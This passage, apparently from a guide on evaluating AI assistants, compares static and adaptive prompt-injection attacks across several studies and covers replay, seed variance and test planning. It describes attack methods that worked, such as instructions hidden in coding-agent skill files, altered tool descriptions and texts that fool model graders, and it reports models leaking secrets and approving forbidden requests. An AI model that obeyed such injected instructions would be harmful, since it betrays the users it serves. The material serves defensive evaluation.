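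| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

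The first row shows that the defences do not cause much of the gap. The template succeeded in only 30% of cases on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the search succeeded in all of them. A low static score for a defended model may therefore mean only that the template was weak.

On GPT-5 Mini the template never worked, even without a defence, so it could not have shown whether any defence helped. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting, a larger drop than sampling error on 80 cases would normally produce. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which fits the other three models better than GPT-5 Mini. They expect several searches per case to achieve a high ASR on GPT-5 Mini too.

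Two of these prompting defences are Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues' best-known figures are for these two defences, with attack success rates as low as 1% under static attacks and above 95% under the search. Both figures depend on the underlying model. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which was already trained to resist injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting's static rate was 28%.

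The search often succeeded early. In the successful cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of replies before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, it was between 38 and 110. A few dozen varied messages written without feedback might therefore have closed part of the gap, but the study did not include that control.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the defences. They followed each original paper's procedure, so the benchmarks, goals and attacks differ. A defence in the table can have a low attack success rate and still make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming data, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

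They also left out defences that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any outside data, because the search was bound to fail in most of the selected cases. Such designs suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read a message before it can plan its actions. Still, the 12 broken defences are not a random sample, so their failure does not show that every kind of defence would fail.

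### People and the search on the same cases

The human competition and the automated search both covered 29 combinations of task, defence and model. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search ran only once.

Three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75%, or about two more of the 29 than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The crowd as a whole found weaknesses the search missed, but the search did about as well as one skilled person.

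Success rates per submission were far lower. On GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Participants did not know whether a defence was present. The difference may reflect who submitted and how often, so it is poor evidence that Spotlighting made the model less secure.

### One attempt compared with fifteen

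Jain and colleagues measured how attack success grows with the number of attempts. Their benchmark, Security Arena, has 21 scenarios in which the target model does work such as reviewing code, drafting replies to support tickets or extracting tasks from meeting notes. The attacker controls one part of the input, such as a single ticket. A program checks the target's output for a specific failure, such as revealing a protected password or granting an approval that the rules forbid. The target has no real tools, so a successful attack produces a forbidden output, not a real action.

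Each run, called a battle, lasts up to 15 rounds and ends at the first success. The attacker sees its earlier messages, the target's replies and feedback from the check. The target starts a new session every round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five battles for every scenario and pair of models, for a total of 945. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won by a given round.

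| Round | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have found almost nothing. But the attackers wrote their first-round messages to open longer attacks, so those messages are not a typical static suite. A suite of attacks that had already worked on other models might have found more.

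The choice of scenarios also widened the gap. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, and they aimed for tasks that were neither trivial nor impossible. Scenarios in which the first attack succeeded would have suited that purpose poorly, so the near-zero rate in round one is partly a product of the design. It can't be used to predict how often first attempts would succeed on office tasks in general.

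Repeated attempts alone could explain some of the growth. Attackers won three of the 945 battles in the first round, or 0.32%. If every later attempt had the same chance, they would have won about 4.7% of battles by round 15, but they actually won 11.4%. This suggests that their chances improved over the rounds, though three successes are too few to estimate the starting rate precisely. A true rate of 0.9% is compatible with the data and would give about 13%.

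The attack success rate (ASR) depended heavily on the attacker model. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker (16.8%), Gemini 38 (12.1%) and GPT-5.4 only 17 (5.4%). A team using only GPT-5.4 would have reported about a third of the ASR that a team using only Opus would have reported on the same targets.

Opus and Gemini also have opposite weaknesses that the totals don't show. In a follow-up, Opus attacked each target in 60 battles per scenario. As a target, Opus gave away a previous user's secret in 38 battles, while Gemini did so in 12. In a scenario where a rejected paper's author falsely claims authority, Gemini approved the paper in 47 battles and Opus in none. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios after seeing the first results, but the contrast appeared again in the new battles.

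### Memory of earlier attempts

Jain and colleagues compared attackers with and without memory. Attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles, while those without it won none. Both had 15 attempts, so the comparison separates the effect of learning from that of retrying. Opus and GPT-5.4 each served as attacker and target in three scenarios, with three battles for each combination of attacker, target and scenario.

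Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 13 wins in 36 battles with memory and none in 36 without it (p = 0.00007). In two of the 13 wins, the target approved code that the attacker had repaired, which is arguably not a failure, and excluding them leaves 11 wins. The size of the effect is much less certain, because 11 of the 13 wins came from Opus and two from GPT-5.4, and the true win rate without memory could still be close to 10%.

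The experiment compares an attacker that learns from earlier attempts with a control that starts afresh each time. The control cannot tell what it has already tried, so it may write much the same opening message 15 times. A static suite of 15 deliberately different messages would avoid that repetition and might succeed more often. The experiment therefore shows how much memory helps this kind of attacker, but probably overstates its advantage over a well-designed static suite.

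Jain and colleagues also varied the target's memory in a different set of three scenarios, with Opus as the attacker. They wrote one set of instructions for an attacker that opens a new session each time and another for one that continues the same conversation, and tested both sets with each kind of target.

| Attacker's instructions | Target starts afresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for separate sessions | 31 of 54 (57%) | 17 of 54 (31%) |
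| Written for one conversation | 2 of 54 (4%) | 8 of 54 (15%) |

Almost all of the drop in the top row came from one scenario, in which the target extracts tasks from meeting notes. The attacker's wins in that scenario fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, wins fell from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36. A target that remembers the conversation may therefore be much safer on some tasks and hardly any safer on others.

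If Jain and colleagues had tried only the instructions in the bottom row, they would have concluded that the same models were several times more secure.

### Gaps measured on selected cases or pooled attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports a smaller average gap than Nasr and colleagues found. It tests representative defences on two small open models, using AgentDojo and its automatic checks. For each defence, it compares the highest ASR among several static attacks with the highest among six adaptive ones. Averaged across defences, the highest ASR rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Some defences with low static ASRs, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, had adaptive ASRs of up to 50.0%.

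He and colleagues measured static attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, to save compute, and they chose the 40 from cases where the model was vulnerable. Static attacks would probably also have done better on those 40 than on all 420. Without the static ASR on the same 40 cases, we can't tell how much of the 20-point increase on Qwen3-4B comes from adaptation. The small sample also makes the adaptive ASR imprecise, since a rate of 50% on 40 cases has a 95% interval from about 35% to 65%.

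Some defences held up better. He et al.'s own method trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request before taking it. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in fewer than 10% of cases, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. These results are encouraging because the cases were picked for vulnerability. But the defence's designers also ran the attacks, and another team might find weaknesses they missed.

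*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested Pictionary, a defence that turns outside text into an image before the model reads it. Models can read the image but are less likely to follow instructions in it. The static suite had seven templates. The adaptive attacks came from two automated methods and from seven experts, who spent 144 hours on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The second benchmark, DirectInject, plants instructions in documents that users supply.

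| Target and benchmark | Text, static | Text, adaptive | Image, static | Image, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, DirectInject | 75.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 17.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DirectInject | 17.9% | 98.2% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, AgentDojo | 29.2% | 83.3% | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo | 1.5% | 97.6% | 0.8% | 9.5% |

The static suite understated the risk that remained with the defence, but in the last row it also missed nearly all of the benefit. In the static tests, the defence lowered Haiku's ASR on AgentDojo only from 1.5% to 0.8%, so a team that relied on them could have decided it wasn't worth installing. Against adaptive attacks, it lowered the ASR from 97.6% to 9.5%.

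The adaptive figures are worst cases. Zhang and colleagues pooled the messages found by all the attackers and tried them on each model, so the figures estimate what an attacker with many known attack messages could achieve, not the success rate of any one method. On AgentDojo, the adaptive figures cover only banking tasks, while the static ones also cover other office work, so the gaps on DirectInject are easier to interpret. The threat model excludes attackers who supply their own images.

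In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three methods that normally improve prompts for ordinary tasks to make models' replies more harmful. The starting prompts came from two public sets, HarmfulQA and JailbreakBench, and GPT-5.1 rated the danger of each reply from 0 to 1. Optimizing the prompts raised the average rating for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, from 0.09 to 0.79.

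This is an average score, not a 79% attack success rate. The methods also optimised the same rating that measured the result, so some of the increase could come from replies that GPT-5.1 rated too highly.

### Tests in which adaptation gained little or nothing

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found no gap. It tested web-browsing agents on simulated sites for banking, email, shopping and similar tasks. Saban wrote attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers and tried more sophisticated ones in later phases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 attacks on multi-step tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends up to 2.6%.

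Four system prompts made no difference to Sonnet 4.6, even though one told the model to follow any instructions it found on the page. Saban reasonably takes this as evidence that the resistance comes from the model's training. The harness could detect failures, since two older models failed in 6% to 7% of simpler tests. The count of 140 excludes a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. The harness had recorded two successes on that task.

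The models may have resisted some attacks only because they lacked the ability to complete the tasks. In the final phase of handwritten attacks, each model faced 20 attacks. Saban separately counted the runs on tasks the model could complete without an attack, which left 18 for Sonnet and ten for GPT-5.4. None of those attacks succeeded either, but the smaller samples are weaker evidence of security.

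Saban then tried an automated attacker that added strings of random tokens to the handwritten attacks. It made five attempts at each of ten combinations of task and attack on each of the two models, and all 100 attempts failed. If those 20 combinations of task, attack and model were a random sample, the attacker could still succeed on as many as 14% of such combinations.

This attacker also had almost no chance to adapt. Its score recorded only success or failure, and every attempt failed, so it never had a better string to build on. The result shows that random additions that take little compute do not make these attacks succeed. Saban acknowledges that a trained attacker or one with many more attempts might still succeed.

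Moving the same two models from a browser to a coding task had a much larger effect. Saban hid instructions in skill files, which are documents that tell a coding agent how to do a job. The most successful handwritten method worked in 40 of 40 runs on Sonnet 4.6, and the best one on GPT-5.4 worked in 79 of 100. Averaged over the methods, the success rates were 33.3% on Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% on GPT-5.4. These attacks worked without adapting during the test, so a static suite aimed at a neglected weakness can reveal far more than an adaptive attacker with five tries in a well-defended setting.

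Developers' own tests also suggest that browser agents have improved quickly. According to Saban, Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 reports a per-scenario attack success rate of 1.29% for browser injection, compared with 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5. That test used best-of-N attacks, so its rate depends on the number of tries and is not directly comparable with Saban's rate of zero.

Knowing the defence does not guarantee a stronger attack either. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses the user's request and records of similar tasks to limit what an assistant may do. They tested it with GPT-5.4 on telecoms tasks from DTap, a benchmark whose attacks come from an automated red-teaming agent. They then tried a handwritten attack designed against the defence, as well as PAIR and an evolutionary search, which both revised their messages after each reply.

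| Attack | No defence | RATION |
|---|---|---|
| Static, from the benchmark | 42.3% | 6.4% |
| Handwritten for RATION | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| PAIR | 64.5% | 12.0% |
| Search | 42.2% | 15.7% |

The handwritten attack did worse than the static one, but the first column shows that it was weak even without a defence. Its author's knowledge of RATION did not make up for an unpersuasive message. The benchmark's static attacks were also stronger than a typical stored template, because an automated attacker had already refined them.

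The search gives better evidence than PAIR of adaptation to a particular defence. Its messages did no better than the static ones against the undefended assistant, but they succeeded about two and a half times as often against RATION, the system they were optimised on. PAIR's messages did better than the static ones against both systems, so some of their advantage came from being stronger attacks in general. Du and colleagues also sent the same messages to seven other defences. The messages were a fixed suite for those systems, so the results cannot show which defence would best withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

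Most successful attacks on RATION changed the descriptions of the assistant's tools, which Du and colleagues had assumed an attacker could not do. When they added a step that restored the original descriptions, the success rate of both adaptive methods fell to 1.2%. If the rerun reused the earlier attack messages, those figures are static results for the repaired system, and a new search might find other attacks that succeed.

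### Where the gap comes from

An adaptive test can give a higher score because the attacker learns, has more tries, or gets cases that are easier to attack, or because the judge counts more replies as successes. The table lists what differed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Learning from replies | Attempts | Cases | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, template and search | Added | One template, then up to 800 replies | Same | Same |
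| Jain and colleagues, rounds 1 and 15 | Added | 1, then up to 15 | Same | Same |
| Jain and colleagues, with and without memory | Added | Same | Same | Same |
| He and colleagues | Added | More | 420, then 40 vulnerable ones | Same |
| Zhang and colleagues, DirectInject | Added | Seven templates, then pooled attacks | Same | Same |
| Shamsi and colleagues | Added | More | Same starting prompts | Same, but the search optimised its score |
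| Saban, handwritten and random additions | Almost none | 1, then up to 5 | Similar | Same |
| Du and colleagues, static and search | Added | More | Same domain | Same |

Only the memory experiment by Jain and colleagues isolates the effect of learning. It shows that learning alone can raise the success rate from zero to about a third, at least for two attacker models on three scenarios. However, learning does not always help. Li's score-guided sampler, which chose reasoning prompts from a known grid, found no more errors than uniform sampling.

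Extra attempts had no measurable effect in that memory experiment, since 15 tries without memory never succeeded. They matter far more when repeating the same message sometimes works, as it did when Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat repeatedly. Large searches such as the one by Nasr and colleagues lack a control that uses several hundred varied messages written without feedback.

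None of these studies isolates the effect of the choice of cases. He and colleagues could do so with little extra work by reporting the static results for their 40 vulnerable cases separately. Saban's two settings show that the effect could be large, but the browser and coding tests also differed in other ways, including the harness and the form of the attack.

The judge is the easiest cause to isolate, because a team can rescore saved replies under a different rule. When Jain and colleagues counted protected text anywhere in the output, including in refusals, the number of successes in their 945 battles rose from 108 (an ASR of 11.4%) to 152 (16.1%). When they kept the original rule but excluded approvals of code that seemed to have been repaired, it fell to 97 (10.3%). Rescoring doesn't capture the judge's full effect, because a different rule during the run would also have changed the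 attacker's feedback and when each battle stopped.

Most of the comparisons used the same judge for static and adaptive attacks, so a change of judge does not explain the gap. The judge's errors can still contribute to it, because false positives accumulate over an adaptive attacker's hundreds of attempts. This risk is lower when the judge checks for specific actions, as in AgentDojo, than when a model rates how dangerous a reply seems.

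A team can measure how much each difference between its static and adaptive tests adds to the gap in results by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the email assistant fails on 5% of cases under a static suite and 60% under an adaptive attacker. The team first runs the static messages on the cases used in the adaptive test and gets a 15% failure rate. It then allows 50 varied messages per case, written without seeing any replies, and gets 30%. Letting the attacker read the replies, with the same 50 attempts, raises the rate to 55%, and switching to the adaptive test's judge raises it to 60%. In this order, the change of cases accounts for 10 points of the gap, the extra attempts for 15, reading the replies for 25 and the change of judge for 5.

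Making the changes in a different order could give each cause a different share, because the causes interact. For example, extra attempts add little on cases that already fail at the first message, and a lenient judge adds more when there are more replies to misjudge. The team should therefore publish the rate at every step and the order of the changes.

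## Repeating an adaptive evaluation: seeds, logs and replay

Suppose a second team wants to check the 60% failure rate that the adaptive attacker reached on the email assistant. The team can resend the saved attack messages, rerun the same attacker from the start, or look for the same weakness with its own attacker. These checks can give different results. A small update may block the saved messages even though a new search still finds others that work. A new search may also miss a weakness that is still there.

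### What to store

The three checks need different records.

| What to repeat | What the first team must keep | What agreement establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The saved prompts | Every message in order, including those that failed; the system prompt, documents and session state; the target's model identifier, settings and dates; the judge and its instructions | The same messages still work on this target |
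| The search procedure | All of the above, plus the attacker's model, version and instructions; what it could see of earlier attempts; the search code and seeds; the attempt budget and stopping rule; the scores it received | This attacker reaches a similar rate with this budget |
| The finding | A description of the weakness that another team can test, with full transcripts, the success criteria and every judge decision | The weakness does not depend on one attacker or one set of messages |

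In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) present PromptSecurity, a testing framework that saves most of this automatically. It ties each result to one combination of model, attack, defence, dataset and judge. The audit record for each combination contains the prompts, replies, judge decisions, settings, dataset identifiers, query counts, calls to helper models, running time and timestamps. For some attacks, the query count includes calls to helper models and judges, so a reader who took it for the attempt budget would overstate how many replies the attacker got from the target.

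Hong and colleagues promise exact replay only for models that the tester runs locally, with fixed seeds and settings and unchanged hardware and software. They treat results on hosted models as measurements from a particular date. Replaying an adaptive attack exactly requires every model in the loop to meet these conditions. In their experiments, five of the 11 targets were local, but attacks that needed a helper model normally used GPT-4o mini, which is hosted. Another team could replay the saved prompts on a local target but could not count on repeating the search that produced them.

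Gaps in a log limit how well an evaluation can be rescored or repeated later. Jain and colleagues saved the attacker's text, the full input, the target's reply and the feedback from the check for each round of their 945 battles between models, so they could rescore the battles under other rules. For a separate set of 1,050 battles on a smaller open model, they have only the outcomes, so nobody can rescore those. They also did not record which revision of each hosted model they used. Some runs used the provider's default sampling settings, which may change.

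Early stops also make the ASR uncertain. Thirteen of the 945 battles ended on an event that the final success rule does not count. The ASR is 11.4% if none of the 13 would have succeeded had they continued, and 12.8% if all of them would have.

### Replaying 62 successful attacks

Jain and colleagues also ran a frozen replay of 62 battles that the attacker had won and for which they had every input up to the winning one. The target had been Claude Opus 4.6 in 12 battles, GPT-5.4 in 12 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38. The researchers sent each battle's inputs, unchanged and in order, to all three models three times each, for a total of 558 trials. Every input opened a new session, and a trial ended at the first success or when the inputs ran out.

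The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%, 95% interval 58.1% to 75.8%) on the model where the attacker had found them. They succeeded in 44 of 372 trials (11.8%, interval 7.3% to 17.2%) on the other two models. The table gives the rate and interval for each pair.

| Attacks found on | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 44.4% (25.0–66.7) | 13.9% (0.0–33.3) | 8.3% (0.0–25.0) |
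| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 2.8% (0.0–8.3) | 69.4% (44.4–91.7) | 72.2% (47.2–94.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 2.6% (0.0–7.9) | 5.3% (0.0–12.3) | 73.7% (62.3–84.2) |

Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. Those found on GPT-5.4 worked about as well on Gemini as on GPT-5.4 itself, but those found on Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. Transfers from GPT-5.4 to Gemini made up 26 of the 44 successes. Without that pair, the transfer rate would be 5.4%.

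The intervals are wide because there are only 12 sequences. Jain and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole sequences, keeping each sequence's nine trials together.

A third of the replays failed on the original target, and most of those failures could be due to chance. A sequence that works half the time enters the collection only if it works during the search, and it then fails in half of its replays. An unannounced model update could also have contributed, but nobody can separate the two causes without the revision numbers. Jain and colleagues did not save the replies from the replay either, so it is impossible to check whether the judge missed some successes.

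Replay is harder when the conversation has several turns, because the attacker's third message may respond to something the target said only in the first run. The tester can resend only the attacker's messages and let the target reply afresh, or send the old conversation, including the target's replies, and ask for only the last reply. The second method tests only the final step rather than the whole exchange, so a report should state which one the tester used.

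### Turning discovered attacks into a regression set

A company can keep the attacks that once worked on its assistant and resend them to every new version. This takes little effort, and a returning weakness should show up quickly. But even the old version will resist some of the attacks when they are resent, although each one succeeded before. If the email assistant behaved like the models in Jain and colleagues' replay, the attacks would succeed in about two thirds of the trials against an unchanged version. Comparing that rate with 100% would suggest that the company had removed a third of the problem when it had changed nothing.

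The company should therefore replay the set on the old and new versions on the same day, several times each, and pair the results by attack. It should not drop an attack after a few failed replays, because an attack that works a third of the time fails three times in a row in about 30% of cases.

A low score on old attacks is also weak evidence about new ones. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tested language models that grade other models' answers. An automated attacker searched for a text that the grader would accept as a correct answer to any maths problem. Gros and Gleave wanted to know whether graders resist such texts better when the answer is presented as the result of a mock tool call, since developers train models to give tool results little authority.

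On GPT-5.4 mini, the attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time with the tool call and 70.9% with everything in one user message. Gros and Gleave then replayed the same attacks on the same model with its reasoning set to medium. The rates fell to 27.1% and 24.8%, which narrowed the gap between the two layouts to 2.3 percentage points. They note that the attacker had not optimised the attacks for this setting. A new search might therefore find stronger attacks, and the gap might return.

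Comparing models on attacks found on one of them is even riskier. Opus has the highest ASR of the three models and Gemini the lowest on the attacks found on Opus, and the order is reversed on the attacks found on Gemini. Pooling all 62 sequences does not fix this, because more than half were found on Gemini. Gemini's ASR falls from 60.8% to 40.3% when those are removed.

A fairer replay compares two models only on attacks found on a third. On the attack sequences found on GPT-5.4, Opus failed in one of 36 trials and Gemini in 26. On those found on Opus, GPT-5.4 failed in five of 36 and Gemini in three, which is no evidence of a difference. These comparisons still depend on which scenarios the sequences came from. The tester has to run the same search, with the same budget, on each model to learn how well it withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

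### How much one search differs from the next

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme variation in this group of studies. The researchers adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps a list of situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They used it to search for prompt injections in a GPT-4o mini agent with simulated email, files, web access and a command line. They compared two rules for deciding whether two situations were the same. One considered only which tools the agent had used, and the other also considered the details of the calls, the outputs and the messages. They tested each rule for 90 seconds on each of five random seeds.

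| Rule | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Mean findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Full details | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

A team that had used only seed 42 would have reported that the detailed rule produced eight times as many findings. With the other four seeds, each rule produced seven findings in total, so the whole difference between the means comes from seed 42.

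Bhatt and colleagues say that the average seemed to settle after three or four seeds, but caution that they looked at only one order of the seeds. Their caution is justified, because in reverse order the detailed rule's running average looks stable over the first four seeds (2.0, 3.0, 2.3 and 1.8), and then the fifth raises it to 4.6.

These results may be a poor guide to a serious test in 2026, because GPT-4o mini is a small, older model and 90 seconds is a very short search. Each finding was also only an alert from an automatic detector, and 70% to 90% of alerts across the experiments were false. Bhatt and colleagues give no count of verified attacks for these ten runs, so the spread partly reflects detector noise.

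In another experiment from their study, three 60-second runs with the same seed produced 7, 0 and 0 findings. The seed does not control the hosted model's replies, and each later step of the search depends on them. A time limit adds more variation because the search makes fewer attempts when the server is slow. A limit on the number of target replies is easier to repeat.

Results were steadier in *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.4 plays a fraudster who writes to an AI agent with access to a user's money and accounts. *SEA* repeated two groups of tasks three times on three target models. The standard deviation of the ASR across repeats ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points and averaged 7.1. The published figures are consistent with groups of only ten and six tasks, so a deviation of 5.8 or 9.6 points would mean that one repeat differed from the other two by a single task.

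The main results of He, Han and colleagues come from single runs of 160 tasks in each language. If the tasks vary independently, a deviation of 7 points on about ten tasks corresponds to slightly less than 2 points on 160. The order of GPT-6 (16.9%) and GPT-5.4 (18.1%) on the Chinese tasks is therefore uncertain, but a deviation of that size is far too small to explain Qwen3-8B's 84.3%. They did not repeat the full set to check this estimate.

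Jain and colleagues repeated their own search on a larger scale, with fresh battles and the same three attackers. Opus gave away the previous user's secret in nine of 15 battles the first time and 30 of 60 the second. Gemini wrongly accepted the rejected paper in eight of 15 and then 26 of 60. Both rates fell by about ten percentage points, but the contrast between the two models held. Another experiment used three batches of 30 battles per target. The attacker won 6, 8 and 10 battles against Opus, 9, 10 and 9 against GPT-5.4, and 18, 20 and 20 against Gemini. Chance easily explains the differences between batches.

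### Resampling both searches and test items

An interval for an adaptive result has to allow for two sources of chance. Another search might have found a better or worse attack, and another set of test items might have been easier or harder. Gros and Gleave's design separates the two. For each grader and layout, they ran 18 searches, with six seeds for each of three attacker models. Each search ran for seven turns and tried one text on 20 items per turn. They then tested the best text from each search on 60 items not used in that search.

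For the email assistant, the same design might have four searches, each producing one attack message, and five new inboxes. A 1 means the assistant obeyed the message.

| Search | Inbox 1 | Inbox 2 | Inbox 3 | Inbox 4 | Inbox 5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The average ASR is 50%. To find its interval, the tester uses a two-level bootstrap, which imitates repeating the whole study:

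1. Draw four searches at random from the table, allowing repeats, for example B, C, C and D.
2. Draw five inboxes in the same way, for example 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and use these for every search.
3. Average the matching cells. Here B succeeds in two of five, C in five of five both times, and D in none, giving 12 out of 20, or 60%.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and drop the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages.

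The remaining averages run from about 5% to 95%. Resampling only the inboxes would give an interval of 35% to 65%, which is far too narrow because it assumes that a new search would find the same four messages. Only more searches can narrow the wider interval much, because even with unlimited inboxes and the same four rates, it would still be 10% to 90%.

To compare two versions of the assistant, the tester uses the same drawn inboxes for both, which keeps the comparison paired, but draws searches separately for each version. Gros and Gleave pair their layouts this way and draw searches separately within each attacker model.

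Their results show how much the searches matter. When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers in a single user message, the 18 attacks had an average ASR of 28%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. With the pretend tool call, the average was 60%, a difference of 31.6 points with an interval from 13.1 to 49.9. Treating the 1,080 verdicts for each layout as independent would have narrowed the interval to about 28 to 36. Across all models and tasks, the tool call clearly raised the ASR in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in one. The other 30 were undecided.

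Hong and colleagues also used 10,000 resamples, but they drew only from their 100 harmful requests and held the models and attack methods fixed. Their intervals show how much the results might change with other requests, but not how much they might change if an attack that searches, such as PAIR, were run again.

Gros and Gleave's two-level interval covers new seeds for their three attacker models, but not a new attacker model. With few searches, the bootstrap interval is also too narrow, because a handful of searches understates the spread of all possible searches. The searches' contribution to the standard error is about 13% too small with four searches and 9% too small with six.

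The average may not be the figure the company cares about, since a real attacker can run several searches and keep the best result. Gros and Gleave therefore also report the 75th percentile of the searches, which was 43% for the single message and 97% for the tool call. The interval for the difference between the two runs from 7 to 84 points, so measuring strong attackers precisely takes more searches than measuring average ones.

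### How many searches to run

The number of seeds needed depends on how much searches vary and how precise the answer must be, so these studies do not support a universal number. If the standard deviation between searches is *s*, a tester who wants a standard error of *e* needs about (*s*/*e*)² searches. With Gros and Gleave's standard deviation of 36 points, an interval of plus or minus 10 points takes about 50 searches. Measuring the difference between their two layouts that precisely would take more than 100 searches for each layout. If the standard deviation were 7 points, two searches would seem to be enough for the single-layout interval.

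The tester rarely knows *s* beforehand, and a few runs give a poor estimate of it. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the value measured in three runs. After five runs, the range is about 0.6 to 2.9 times, and after 18, about 0.75 to 1.5 times. For example, the number of findings under Bhatt and colleagues' detailed rule has a standard deviation of 6.5 with all five seeds and 1.7 without seed 42.

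Three to five searches can therefore show that a result is unstable, but not that it is stable. They may be enough when the gap is very large, as it was between Opus and Gemini on the two scenarios that Jain and colleagues repeated. For smaller gaps, a pilot of about ten searches gives a first estimate of *s*, which the tester can use to calculate the final number of searches.

An evaluation also needs many searches when each one produces only a success or a failure. Jain and colleagues' intervals for each combination of attacker, target and scenario averaged 57 points wide with five battles and 18 points wide with 60.

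Evidence is scarcest on what happens when another team repeats a search months later. In all of these studies, the original researchers repeated their own searches, with their own code and mostly within a short period. Their figures measure variation between searches under nearly constant conditions, so a second team using a newer version of a hosted attacker or judge should expect more variation.

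## Choosing and combining designs: a worked test plan

A company releasing a new version of its email assistant may want to claim that the new version works better than the old one, rarely makes mistakes and resists attacks. No single test design can support all three claims, so the company should decide what it wants to claim before anyone writes a prompt. A draft NIST method called TEVV-Athlon follows this order. Corporate Compliance Insights, which describes the method for compliance staff, warns that a passing score can create false confidence if the test was not designed to find out what the company needed to know.

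### Matching the design to the claim

| Claim | Design that can support it | Common wrong substitute |
|---|---|---|
| "Version B is better than A on these tasks" | Fixed prompts, run several times on both versions and paired by prompt | Two totals from different prompts or different months |
| "Format changes the answer" | Combinatorial prompts that cross formats with tasks, with every prompt repeated | One reworded copy of each task, run once |
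| "Failures in ordinary use are below 1%" | Prompts sampled at random from a record of ordinary use | The pass rate on a handwritten suite |
| "A determined attacker with this budget fails" | Adaptive adversarial prompts from several capable attackers, with several searches each | Stored attacks that once worked on other models |

The substitutes are tempting because they produce the same kind of number. But the pass rate on a handwritten suite depends on how many hard prompts its author chose to include, so a pass rate of 99.5% doesn't establish a failure rate below 1%. Another author could have written a suite on which the same assistant scored 90%.

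Three of the claims contain a limiting phrase: "on these tasks", "in ordinary use" and "with this budget". If a summary drops the phrase, the claim becomes broader than the test can support. The fourth claim is too broad even with its limit, because it generalises from the attackers in the test to every determined attacker. It would be safer to name the attackers and report that they failed.

### Dividing 20,000 calls

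Suppose the company can afford 20,000 target calls. A target call is one complete reply from the assistant, including any actions it takes with its tools. The assistant may query its underlying model several times per reply, and the attackers and judges also need calls, so the company will pay for more than 20,000 model calls in total.

| Part | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
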